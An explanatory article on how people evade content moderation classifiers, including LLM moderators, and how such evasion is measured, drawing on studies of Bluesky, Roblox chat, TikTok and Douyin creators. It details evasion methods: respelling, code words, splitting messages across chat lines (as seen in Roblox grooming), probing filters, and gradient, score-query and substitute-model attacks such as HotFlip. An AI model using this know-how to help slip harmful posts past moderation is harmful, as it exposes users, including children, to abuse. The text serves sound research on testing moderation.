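# How Content Moderation Classifiers Are Tested Against People Who Try to Evade Them

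## What does a moderation classifier do, and what counts as evading it?

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on whatever breaks them. The largest platforms have too much content to check by hand. People posted hundreds of billions of new pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures from their owner, Meta, quoted by Social Media Today, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. Platforms therefore use software to check content first, and human reviewers see a small part of the total. A moderation classifier is any automated system that scores or labels user content against a platform's rules, from a list of forbidden words to a large language model.

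Some users type "seggs" for sex or "unalive" for kill because they expect the usual word to get the post removed. Wording chosen to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined, is called algospeak. An evader is a person who alters content so that the classifier misses it but the intended readers still understand it. Platforms treat evaders as a permanent problem, and Meta's *How technology detects violations* warns that "people will keep trying to evade our technology".

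### From submission to outcome

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes its moderation decisions as an open stream of data. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, used that stream to study 10.6 million labels from 2025. When a user posts a photograph with a caption, Bluesky sends the image to a commercial service, Hive, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of about a hundred visual concepts. A second program compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds. In the version of its code that Bluesky made public in 2024, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more attaches the label "self-harm". The label then determines what other users see. By default, the app hides posts labeled "porn", puts a warning in front of those labeled "self-harm", and shows artistic nudity as normal. Automated labels arrive quickly,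 with half of the "porn" labels appearing within 5.5 seconds of the post. Takedowns, which are used for the worst cases, took a median of 8.5 hours, which Singh and colleagues interpret as a sign of human involvement.

Bluesky is slower to label insults in plain text. Human reviewers apply the labels for rude, intolerant and threatening posts, mostly after somebody reports them, and the median delay for the "rude" label was 8.4 days.

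Other platforms arrange the same steps differently. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that one model predicts whether a post breaks a rule, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. Demotion leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people, and its author may never find out. Meta ranks the review queue by how much harm a post could do, how quickly it is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. The game platform Roblox masks words in chat with hash signs, which the sender can see and respond to. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents users who respell a word right after it is masked. Smaller sites often buy classifier scores from a vendor, then pick the threshold and choose what happens to flagged posts. According to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), this may be a human check of everything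 flagged, a human check of borderline posts only, or automatic deletion.

A threshold can vary with the number of posts that arrive and the number that staff can read. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system that ranks all posts by hatefulness score and sends reviewers as many of the top-ranked posts as they can read. If they can read 5,000 out of a million, the cutoff is the top 0.5%, whatever score that corresponds to. An evader facing such a system only has to move a post a little way down the ranking, below the many posts that are offensive but not hateful, and does not have to make it look innocent. In the study's data, these offensive posts made up 38% of the top 0.5%, averaged across languages.

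### How different classifiers read a post

A word list compares the characters of a post with stored strings, so "seggs" passes until someone adds it to the list. Developers can make the matching looser, for instance by ignoring spaces and punctuation, but loose matching also catches innocent text. Early filters, for example, blocked the name of the English town Penistone. Coded language, meaning ordinary or invented words that carry a prohibited meaning for those who know the code, is a worse problem for a list than odd spelling. If dealers agree to call a drug by the name of a vegetable, adding that name to the list also blocks posts about cooking the vegetable.

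A trained text classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using a list. People label a large number of posts under the platform's guidelines, and the model learns which features of a text go with a violation; *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this as the standard way of building moderation systems. The text is first cut into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers that it learned in training. A common word is usually a single token, but an unusual spelling is split, so "seggs" might become "seg" and "gs", neither of which the model is likely to associate strongly with sex. The rest of the sentence still counts, so a respelling tends to lower the score but may not bring it under the threshold. A code word keeps its familiar tokens, but the model has learned them from ordinary uses, such as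 the thousands of harmless posts that mention the vegetable. Unless the surrounding words give the code away or the labelled examples included it, the score will be low, and the remedy is to collect and label new examples.

An LLM moderator is a large language model prompted or fine-tuned to act as a moderation classifier. In the prompted form, the platform writes its policy into the model's instructions, so it can change a rule by editing the text, without a new set of labelled posts. The model also tokenises its input, but it has learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing, including slang and bad spelling, so it can often work out "seggs" from the fragments and the sentence around them. It can sometimes do the same for a code word that people have discussed in public. If a small group invented the code last week, the model has only the context to go on. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026)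 point out in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that, because these systems work mainly on tokenised text, they often overlook the visual cues that people use when they read.

Meta is moving towards these more capable systems. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), it claims that they can understand fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. Its worked example is detecting a fake online shop with a suspicious web address, which is a different skill, and the announcement gives no detection rate for coded language.

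### Counting the mistakes

To find out how much Bluesky's moderation misses, Singh and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 posts from all those published in 2025. Two authors judged each post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

| | Bluesky labelled it | Bluesky did not |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to the annotators | 6 | 21 |
| Permitted, according to the annotators | 0 | 973 |

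A false negative is a harmful post that the system lets through, and there were 21. A false positive is a permitted post that the system flags, and there were none. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the system catches, here 6 out of 27, or 0.222. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, here 6 out of 6. With only 27 harmful posts, a standard 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.41. The perfect precision comes from only six flagged posts and is partly luck, since annotators agreed with only 83.7% of Bluesky's labels in a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts.

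Most of the low recall also comes from the human reviewers rather than the software. Seventeen of the 27 harmful posts belonged to categories that reviewers handle, and they had labelled none of them. Of the ten in automated categories, the system caught six. A figure for the whole pipeline can differ greatly from one for the classifier inside it, so a test of evasion has to make clear which it measures.

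When a platform raises its threshold, it flags fewer permitted posts but misses more harmful ones. Singh and colleagues took 336 unlabelled image posts that closely resembled posts Bluesky had labelled, and ran them through a copy of the automated pipeline. The copy flagged 47, and annotators found 36 unsafe posts among the rest. For 22 of these, the classifier had scored a relevant concept at 0.55 or higher, but below the threshold. For the other 14, the high scores were for concepts that the rules did not use. Lowering the thresholds would catch some of the 22, but would also flag more permitted images.

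LLM moderators face the same trade-off. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 4,000 hand-labelled Bluesky posts. On the randomly drawn posts, Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, reached a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55, so nearly half of what it flagged was permitted. Shorter instructions made over-flagging worse. Models given only the names and definitions of the labels flagged about twice as many posts as models also given the detailed rules. Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to screen chatbot conversations, reached a recall of only 0.50 and a precision of 0.16, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general model it derives from reached 0.83 and 0.30. Evasion experiments against a chatbot guard are therefore weak evidence about a platform that prompts a general model.

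Companies tend to publish precision. Meta reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Those percentages cover only the posts that Meta removed, so they exclude posts that successfully evaded moderation.

### Misses, disguises and nervous authors

In the simplest case, a harmful post gets through without any disguise. A threshold or a gap in the rules is enough to explain how each of the 36 images above got through this way.

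Evasion occurs only when someone alters a harmful post, the classifier passes the altered version but would have caught the original, and the intended readers still understand it. Testers can most easily neglect the second condition, because checking it means running the original through the classifier too. If a classifier misses 30 out of 100 threats as first written and 50 of the same 100 after respelling, the respelling accounts for a net increase of 20 misses. Someone who reports only the 50 cannot tell how much of that result is due to the classifier's weakness and how much to the respelling.

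Some people also disguise posts that the rules allow. A woman whose brother died by suicide might write that he "unalived himself" because she has heard, perhaps wrongly, that the platform buries posts containing the word "suicide". A classifier that lets her post through has made the right decision, but a researcher who collects posts by searching for "unalive" and counts every unflagged one as a miss would record her as a successful evader. If engineers then added "unalive" to a word list, her post and others like it would become false positives.

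### Two audiences

The word "evasion" comes from computer security, where it has a slightly different sense. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, describes evasion attacks as changes to an input, often imperceptible to humans, that make a model misclassify it. In the typical example, tiny changes to an image's pixels make the model mislabel it, though a person sees the same picture as before. These attacks don't require anyone to read the input, so an attacker who wants only a wrong label and doesn't need to hide the attempt can even use an input that means nothing to a person.

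Someone trying to evade a moderation classifier on a social platform has to get a post past the classifier while keeping its message clear to readers. This rules out most ways of fooling a model, since text scrambled beyond recognition would pass the filter but mean nothing to readers. The disguise can be obvious, however, as long as the message survives. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* with a pirated stream of a boxing match. The pirate crops the picture or films a television screen to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. They describe the attacker as "colluding with the human viewers", who put up with the altered picture because they want to see the fight.

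Readers differ in how much disguise they will tolerate, though. Members of a group can learn a code and keep up with its changes, but the target of a threat hasn't agreed to learn one, and the threat fails if the target can't understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) found that heavier disguise made text harder to understand as well as harder to detect, in experiments that used language models in place of people. Readers who do understand a disguised message can also report it. On Bluesky, reviewers judge rude and threatening text mainly after a report, so the target is the person most likely to get a disguised threat removed.

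## How do people disguise what they post, and how is this known?

Few of the disguises people use on social platforms are new. Users of early bulletin boards wrote "h4cker" for "hacker", mostly as a joke, and Chinese internet users developed many political euphemisms decades ago, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*. Automated moderation has given ordinary users a reason to write this way about sex education, films and the news.

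### The forms a disguise takes

The simplest disguise changes the letters of a word. A writer drops a letter, adds a space or a full stop, or swaps a letter for a symbol of similar shape, such as "@" for "a". Readers recognize the word from its shape and context, but software that compares characters receives a different string. The method varies by script. Several Arabic letters share one basic shape and differ only in their dots, and Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic* describes users who leave the dots out, as writers did a thousand years ago. In Chinese, writers replace a character with Latin letters from pinyin, the standard system for spelling Chinese pronunciation. One of Zhao's examples takes 精灵 ("elf"), a word few people would expect a platform to forbid, and writes it as 精L.

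"Seggs" is also a sound-alike, for "sex". Other sound-alikes are ordinary words, such as "panini" for "pandemic" or "corn" for "porn". An emoji can then replace the sound-alike, so that an ear of corn refers to pornography, and a reader who doesn't know that "corn" means "porn" will struggle to understand the emoji.

A code word doesn't have to look or sound like the word it replaces. Philenews' *Social Media* describes how Alex Pearlman, a comedian and commentator, began calling Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man" after TikTok removed several of his videos about the case. Some of his audience no longer knew whom he meant. Paraphrase goes further and leaves no unusual word in the text. The writer describes a thing instead of naming it, reorders the sentence, or writes a number's digits as words.

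In a chat, a writer can also split one message over several turns. Each line looks harmless or meaningless alone, but the other person reads them together. This works only if the moderation software judges one line at a time.

Text inside an image reaches the platform as pixels, so software has to recognise the letters before it can assess the words. This applies to screenshots of posts and to captions burned into video frames. In a video, people can also put part of a message in speech or gesture, for example by saying a word aloud but altering it in the caption. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) therefore classifies TikTok disguises across writing, speech and image. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) examines far-right use of TikTok's shared audio clips, which can contain the message even when the written caption does not.

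Users can find a disguise by probing, which means sending one variant after another and watching which get through. Probing requires feedback, and platforms differ in how much they give. On Roblox, the sender immediately sees hash signs in place of blocked text. A TikTok creator whose video reaches few people can't easily tell whether it was penalized or was just dull.

### Chat recorded from the screen on Roblox

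The most detailed account of people working around a live filter comes from *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. Roblox, which has many child players, gives researchers no way to download chat, so the researchers joined public servers of four popular games (Brookhaven RP, Adopt Me!, Royale High and Berry Avenue RP) and recorded the chat window as video without chatting themselves. They recorded at various times in 2024 and 2025, covering the versions for ages 9 and up and for ages 13 and up, and used text-recognition software to turn the video into text. They checked the software against 10,731 messages they had typed out by hand. It had recovered about 92% of them, and the recovered wording was on average 97% similar to the original.

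They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked part or all of 88,273 lines, a little over 4%. (The figures for the four games add up to 88,723, so the published total probably has two digits swapped.)

The researchers first looked for harmful chat that the filter had let through. They cut the messages into conversations of 50 lines and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, pick out those that looked unsafe. On 2,000 conversations that people had labelled, the model found 71% of the unsafe ones, but only 31% of what it flagged was unsafe. The researchers then read 440 conversations that the model had marked as unsafe with high confidence, and agreed in 322 cases. Much of what they found involved no disguise. Grooming, in which someone builds a child's trust to exploit the child, often appeared as a series of ordinary questions about age, home and other apps, and the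 filter had little to act on in any single line.

For the second part, on evasion, the researchers looked for users with at least seven messages that Roblox had masked. They grouped these users by the share of their chat that Roblox had masked, then drew people from each group and each game. They stopped when three users in a row had added no new technique. By then they had read 12,612 messages and studied 94 users.

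The most common technique was to resend a masked sentence in pieces over the next few lines, sometimes breaking a single word in two. Other users reworded the message, for instance by switching from digits to number words, or by moving their name from the end of a sentence to the beginning. Some respelled the masked word or replaced letters with symbols. Users used code words only to replace swear words in insults, and the rest of the sentence usually made them obvious. One user probed Roblox's filter while trying to mention another app. After the filter masked the app's name, the user tried an abbreviation, complained about the hash signs, and then described the name instead of writing it.

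All of this took place within a few lines of chat, and it shows that ordinary users revise their messages in response to a filter. It is much harder to say how often they succeed. The recordings show chat only after Roblox has filtered it, so the researchers had to infer what the hash signs replaced from the surrounding lines. A readable line that follows a masked one may be the same message in disguise, a milder version of it, or a different remark. The researchers also could not find out whether Roblox would have masked the plain version of a line that got through, so some apparent evasions may be messages the filter would have missed anyway.

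The choice of users also limits the findings. The sample excludes people whose disguises always worked, because they had no masked messages, and people who stopped after one masked message. The study therefore can't show how common evasion is on Roblox, or whether masking makes most people give up or try harder. The researchers describe a cycle in which users refine their disguises after each masked message. This fairly describes some of the 94 users, but the researchers were looking for people who behave this way.

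Some apparent disguises may be accidents. The researchers acknowledge that many players are still learning to write, and that text recognition left errors in the data. A child's misspelling, a misread letter and a deliberate respelling can look the same in a transcript. The data may also be missing some real disguises. To remove duplicates, the researchers deleted messages that were more than 85% similar to another, which could have removed retries in which the user changed a single letter.

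### Creators who expect the filter to misread them

Chat logs seldom show why people disguise what they write. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), whose work Zhao builds on, interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they use algospeak. They compiled 70 algospeak terms from news articles and social media, searched TikTok for each, and wrote to 198 people whose videos used one. The 19 who agreed were between 19 and 32 years old. Nearly all were White, 15 lived in the United States, and each had at least 14,000 followers. Their videos covered subjects including sex education, sexual assault, pole dancing, books and comedy.

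These creators said they disguised content that TikTok's rules allowed. Most believed that software searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for particular words without considering the context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment because the word "harassment" appeared in it, but took no action when she partly censored the word. Several whispered sensitive words or replaced them in speech because they suspected TikTok scanned the audio too. Others labelled pictures of themselves "fake body", which hid nothing from viewers, in the hope that the software would not mistakenly count the image as nudity.

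They had learned these habits by trial and error and by watching other creators. Some had noticed that a term stopped working once it became popular, and that TikTok recognised simple letter substitutions sooner than invented words. Not all of them thought disguise was necessary. One creator, who talked openly about abortion rights, was surprised that others thought TikTok would check for the word.

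The interviewers found their participants through videos that were still online, so the sample leans towards creators for whom algospeak appeared to work. The searches also produced some evidence that it does not always work. For three of the 70 terms, TikTok returned no videos but displayed a reminder of its rules or the number of a crisis line, so at least its search function already recognised those terms.

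Interviews can't show how often creators disguise a word, so Zhao set out to count using film recaps, in which a narrator retells a film over clips from it. These videos are popular in China and contain plenty of killing, drugs and police. Zhao collected 200,913 of them from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of these channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with a much larger following there. The narrator says the original word and the creator alters only the caption, so the word can be identified from the audio. Software extracted the captions, and a version of GPT-4o that Zhao had fine-tuned suggested which strings of Latin letters stood for Chinese words. Zhao checked the suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

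About 80% of the channels had at least one altered word, but only 15% of the videos did. The figures below cover some of the topics and count only words that at least one creator altered somewhere in the collection.

| Topic of the word | Times altered | Times written plainly | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.47% |
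| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.23% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 58,269 | 2.65% |
| Superlatives ("most", "first") | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.79% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 87,713 | 1.18% |

Even words about killing appeared in plain form about 94% of the time. Zhao counted only replacements with Latin letters, not emoji, omitted words or euphemisms, so the true rate of disguise is higher. Most videos contained no alterations, but in about 9% of videos, creators altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

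Superlatives are on the list because Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best". The law concerns advertisements, but creators also altered these words when retelling films. Zhao's dictionary contains very few references to political leaders or LGBTQ subjects, probably because creators avoid those subjects altogether, which a count of disguised words can't detect.

### Who hides what, and why

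How people disguise their posts depends on what they want. A harasser usually wants the target to understand at once, which fits what the Roblox researchers saw: the insults were only lightly altered and easy to guess. Someone grooming a child may hold most of the conversation in plain language and need to disguise only a username, a phone number or the name of another app. Getting one of these past the filter may be enough, because the conversation then moves somewhere the first platform can't monitor.

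A spammer or fraudster sends the same offer to thousands of people and profits if a few respond, so they can try many variants even if most are blocked. The text also has to make sense to strangers, so it can't be written in a private code. The film-recap creators have a commercial motive too, although they are not defrauding anyone. They need a large audience, but they may have more reason than most to avoid attention because many of the films are not licensed in China.

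Some people who evade moderation still want others to find their posts. In 2016, Chancellor and colleagues studied Instagram communities that promote eating disorders, after Instagram had restricted the hashtags that members used to find each other. The members switched to altered spellings, and according to Zhao's summary, the communities that did so grew even stronger. The members had to settle on the same variants, because a hashtag is useless if everyone respells it differently. A platform can follow shared spellings more easily than improvised ones, but each new restriction gives members a reason to agree on a new spelling.

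Much of the evidence from outside the English-speaking world concerns political speech. Hosny and Nasef (2025), in *Lexical algorithmic resistance*, collected Facebook data to study how Arab users altered words in posts supporting Palestinians, from the Sheikh Jarrah evictions of May 2021 through the war that began in October 2023. They catalogued the techniques and the most frequent keywords, and found that both varied, with regional differences in vocabulary. They could only collect posts that were still on Facebook, and they couldn't determine whether Facebook would have removed the same posts in plain Arabic. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) conducted interviews, focus groups and surveys in North Africa, where speakers of Maghrebi Arabic said they used algospeak because they believed platforms were censoring them for political reasons.

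Some evidence supports that belief. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, gave 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted to Arab annotators, ten for each post, and asked them whether the posts broke Facebook's published rules. They report a clear gap between the annotators' reading of the rules and Facebook's enforcement. The sample included only deleted posts, so the result doesn't give an error rate for Facebook's Arabic moderation, and the annotators may have read the rules more generously than Facebook intended. Waging Nonviolence (2025), a campaigning outlet, cites a report that Meta's software removed posts in the West Bank and Gaza at a confidence of only 25%. If that score were a true probability, three out of four posts at the threshold would have broken no rules. The figure is second-hand, but a threshold near it would give people a good reason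 to disguise their words even when their posts were within the rules.

Sex educators and members of minorities report the same experience on TikTok. In the interviews, gay and Black creators said that TikTok had restricted videos for naming the group they belonged to, so they respelled "lesbian" or "Black". Their respellings look the same as those of people hiding content that breaks the rules. A classifier that treats respelling as a sign of rule-breaking will therefore penalise these creators for the new spelling, after they say they were already penalised for the usual one.

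### Does algospeak work?

The platforms say that people don't need to disguise their words. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reprinted a BBC article in which a YouTube spokesperson stated that "YouTube does not have a list of banned or restricted words". Meta and TikTok also denied having one. Even if these denials are true, creators can still be right that respelling helps, because it can lower a trained classifier's score without any list.

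The fear of being misread also has a basis. In 2026 TikTok's automated system removed a video by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that explained how to recognise misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that TikTok classed the video as violent and criminal behaviour and rejected an appeal. After the charity published its complaint, TikTok restored the video and admitted an error. TikTok also removed the comedian Pearlman's Epstein videos, while the ones he posted on Instagram and YouTube stayed up. These cases show that creators can lose a permitted video because of its subject, but not that a different spelling would have saved it.

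All 19 creators in the interviews said that they had less trouble after they started using algospeak, and one put its success rate at 90%. But none of them could test whether algospeak was the reason. A creator who changes a word usually also posts a different video, on a different day, to an audience that may have grown, and can't know what would have happened with the original word. If TikTok removes only a small share of videos on a subject, nearly all of a creator's videos will stay up with or without algospeak, so it will seem to work nearly every time.

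The film recaps are a better, though indirect, check on the belief that Douyin penalises every use of a word for killing. If it did, creators who earn their living there would be unlikely to write such words plainly nineteen times out of twenty. However, Zhao collected the videos from YouTube, and the Douyin versions may differ. Douyin denies the rule. A vice-president said that the restrictions on wording apply to people selling goods, and called the lists of forbidden words that circulate among creators "just rumors". The company also claims that it can recognise altered words, which would make disguising them useless even where a restriction exists.

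To find out what creators think is forbidden, Zhao ran a sample of the captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check a text before posting. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words in the sample that creators had altered, and they also flagged about 4,000 words that creators had left alone. The people who sell these tools evidently have a different idea of what the filter looks for than the creators who try to get past it.

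Advertising is the only area where creators seem to follow a rule that is known to exist. Zhao identified 498 videos in which the creator paused the film to promote a product, which the advertising law covers. Creators altered 3.0% of superlatives in these videos, against 2.2% in videos without an advertisement that the same channels posted on the same day. For words about poison and drugs, the rate was lower in the advertising videos, at 2.6% against 5.4%, and Zhao has no explanation for the difference. The numbers are uncertain because there are so few advertising videos, but they suggest that creators pay attention to explicit warnings when money is at stake and otherwise follow custom.

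A disguised post can also stay online because nobody moderated it, rather than because the disguise worked. In *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, researchers tracked TikTok videos built on far-right audio to see which ones disappeared. Very few did, even among videos with explicit hatred in the sound or text. The researchers attribute this partly to TikTok's reliance on user reports. If they had tracked only the coded videos, they might have concluded that the coding kept those videos online.

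The best evidence that disguise works comes from Roblox, where the filter acts within seconds and visibly masks text. Users repeatedly saw a line masked, changed it, and saw the new version appear. It is still uncertain what the hash signs covered, but it is hard to explain all of these sequences as coincidence. In the language-model experiments in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, detection also fell as disguise became heavier. These findings may not hold on TikTok or Douyin, whose classifiers, thresholds and penalties are different and mostly secret.

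To answer that question, someone would have to post the same message in plain and disguised form from comparable accounts, in random order, and record both removals and reach. They would need many pairs, since removals are rare and reach varies greatly between videos. Posting harmful messages would also expose real users to them, so an outside team could probably run the experiment only with content that the rules allow. EFF, the digital-rights group, has described a European collective called Tracking Exposed that used a partly similar method. Its volunteers installed browser plug-ins that recorded what platforms recommended to them, and the collective combined those records with automated tests. The 2025 and 2026 studies of Chinese captions and far-right audio analysed what other people had posted and included no paired posts.

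## How does a human evader differ from an attacker who computes gradients?

Much of the research on fooling classifiers assumes an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate which letter of a post to change. A teenager who respells an insult has no copy and has to guess, but she can use any wording her friends will understand. A classifier may resist the first kind of attacker and still miss the teenager's post, so a test's result depends on which kind it simulates.

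### Two threat models

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can therefore compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the model's output changes with small changes to each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe some outcome.

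Researchers use terms such as "black-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite a paper whose black-box attacker has "no access to the target model" but has "API access to ...". They recommend stating what the attacker knows about each part of the system and how much human time and computation the attack takes. The table below compares a typical text experiment with an ordinary user on a platform.

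| | Attacker who computes gradients | Human evader |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model mislabel a given text | Keep a post up and have the intended readers understand it |
| Knowledge | The model's weights | Experience, rumour and what other users write |
| Feedback | The exact score of any text, at once | Masking, removal or low reach, often late and unexplained |
| Number of tries | As many as the computer can run | Usually a few, under an account the platform can ban |
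| Allowed changes | A set fixed in advance, such as 10% of the characters | Anything the readers still understand, including code words and rewriting |
| Cost | Computing time and expertise | Time, confused readers and possibly the account |

Facebook's defence against spam shows how little feedback an outsider may get. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers, which check in turn whether a script is producing the activity, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether the account behaves unlike a normal user's, and whether the content breaks a rule. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The same post can also get different responses at different times, including a ban or a request for proof that the user is human.

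Most black-box methods require sending many test messages in a short time, and the layer that detects scripts also stops anyone who does this. Someone who posts a respelled insult from her own account at a normal pace would ordinarily pass the first three layers without trying, so the content classifier is the main automated obstacle for her. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the classifier to be small in scale and come from real users.

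### Writing down the two problems

Let *s(x)* be the score a classifier gives to a post *x*, and suppose the platform flags every post that scores at least *t*. The white-box attacker starts from a post and a permitted set *A(x)*, which contains every altered version the rules of the experiment allow. The task is to find the version with the lowest score:

$$x^{*}=\underset{x'\in A(x)}{\arg\min}\; s(x')$$

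Gilmer and colleagues give the equivalent for images, where the attacker may usually use any picture that differs from the original by less than a fixed amount. This kind of limit is popular partly because a computer can easily check it.

The human evader doesn't need the lowest score. Let *U(x)* be all the wordings that her intended readers would understand as the same message. She needs one of them to pass:

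$$\text{find any } x'\in U(x)\ \text{ with }\ s(x')<t$$

A human evader knows neither *s* nor *t*. She learns only whether the post disappeared or reached few people, perhaps days later, and a report from an annoyed reader can have the same effect as a high score. But she has a good sense of what belongs in *U(x)* because she knows her readers. No formula defines that set, so a computer can't search it directly.

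### How a gradient selects a letter

In a picture, an attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but there is nothing halfway between the letters "a" and "b". Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text anyway. A character-level model receives each character as a row of numbers with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the symbol present is 1 and the others are 0. Changing "a" to "b" at position *i* lowers the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for "b" from 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore estimate the effect of the swap by subtracting one slope from another:

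$$\text{estimated change in score}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues write this for the model's loss, a measure of its error, which rises as the score of a harmful post falls. The attacker runs the model once forwards and once backwards on the text to get all the slopes, then uses them to rank every possible swap. Without gradients, the attacker would have to run the model separately for each swap, which means 13,800 runs to find a single change in a post of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols. To find several changes that work together, HotFlip makes the most promising swaps, computes new slopes for each result, and repeats, keeping a fixed number of the best versions at every step.

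In one test, an attacker used gradients to fool a model that sorts news stories into four topics. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters and kept the ten best versions at each step. This fooled the model on more than 90% of the stories, even when a success required the model to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. When the required confidence was only 50%, the attacker changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. An attacker who tried random letters without gradients had much less success. In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" changed the model's label for a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. Human readers' median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.49% to 85.71% after the changes.

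These results come from a 2017 news classifier that reads single characters, so they do not show how often the attack would succeed against a current moderation system. The method of estimating a swap's effect from gradients applies to any text model where an attacker can compute them, including models that read tokens instead of characters.

### One insult and a classifier with three weights

A logistic classifier adds up the weights of the words in a post, plus a constant called the bias, and converts the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the bias is −1, a certain insult has a weight of +3, each friendly word has a weight of −0.8, and any spelling not in the classifier's vocabulary has a weight of 0. The platform flags posts that score 0.5 or more.

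| Post | Sum | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult as usually spelled | 2.0 | 0.88 | Flagged |
| The insult and one friendly word | 1.2 | 0.77 | Flagged |
| The insult and two friendly words | 0.4 | 0.60 | Flagged |
| The insult and three friendly words | −0.4 | 0.40 | Passes |
| The insult in an unknown spelling | −1.0 | 0.27 | Passes |
| A friendly word in place of the insult | −1.8 | 0.14 | Passes |

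In this model, the slopes of the sum are the weights. The white-box attacker subtracts 3 from 0 and knows that an unknown spelling will lower the sum by 3. If the rules allow only added words, the attacker divides the excess of 2 by 0.8, gets 2.5, and knows that it will take three friendly words. The attacker can work all this out before posting anything.

Estimates based on the slopes of the score itself are less exact. The curve is fairly flat at 0.88, so the estimated score after the respelling is about 0.57, while the actual score is 0.27. The estimates still rank the possible changes correctly. The attacker needs only that ranking, because running the model on the best candidate gives its true score.

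If the rules allow any swap, the attacker will choose the last row, which has the lowest score but no longer contains an insult. This counts as a success in the experiment, but it is useless to someone who wants to insult a person. Experiments on text therefore need a rule that swaps must preserve the meaning.

The human evader may try the respelling first, because she has seen other people do it, and succeed immediately. If she tries adding friendly words instead, the platform removes both the post with one friendly word and the post with two. She can't see that the score has fallen from 0.88 to 0.60, so she may reasonably conclude that friendly words don't help. If her third version passes the classifier but the person it targets reports it, a reviewer may remove it, and she will wrongly conclude that the classifier caught it.

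### Attackers with partial information

Some attackers can't read the weights but can see the classifier's scores. A vendor that sells moderation to small websites, for example, may return a score for every text a customer submits. An attacker with this access to the toy classifier would see the score fall from 0.88 to 0.77 after adding one friendly word, and would know to add more. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a simple version of this search, applied to malicious files. The attacker makes small random changes, keeps the one with the best result, and repeats the process from that version. This uses many more queries than a gradient search but needs no knowledge of the model.

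Published success rates can be too optimistic, even for attacks on a service that answers every query. Studies of image classifiers have reported that black-box attacks succeed more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the gap to common mistakes in those studies.

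Attackers who see only decisions know whether a message passed, but not by how much. The Roblox players who changed a masked line and sent it again were in roughly this position. An attacker with a program can still learn a surprising amount from yes-or-no answers by searching for pairs of nearly identical messages on opposite sides of the threshold.

An attacker can also practise on a substitute model and send only the finished version to the platform. The substitute can be a copy trained on the target's outputs or an existing classifier that does a similar job. *White-to-Black* (2019) uses the text changes HotFlip makes to fool one model to train a second model, which learns to produce such changes without access to gradients.

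Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, tested how well an attacker can use a ready-made classifier as a substitute for the target. Their targets were three entries from an academic competition, a list of offensive words, and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. For each attack, they gave the attacker one classifier as the substitute and measured the effect on the others. In the more successful version, the attacker deleted the words of a tweet one at a time to see which deletions lowered the substitute's score most, then replaced those words with others that people use in similar contexts. Some of the replacements came from 8.5 million deleted tweets that the classifiers had not flagged, which probably included evasive spellings by real users.

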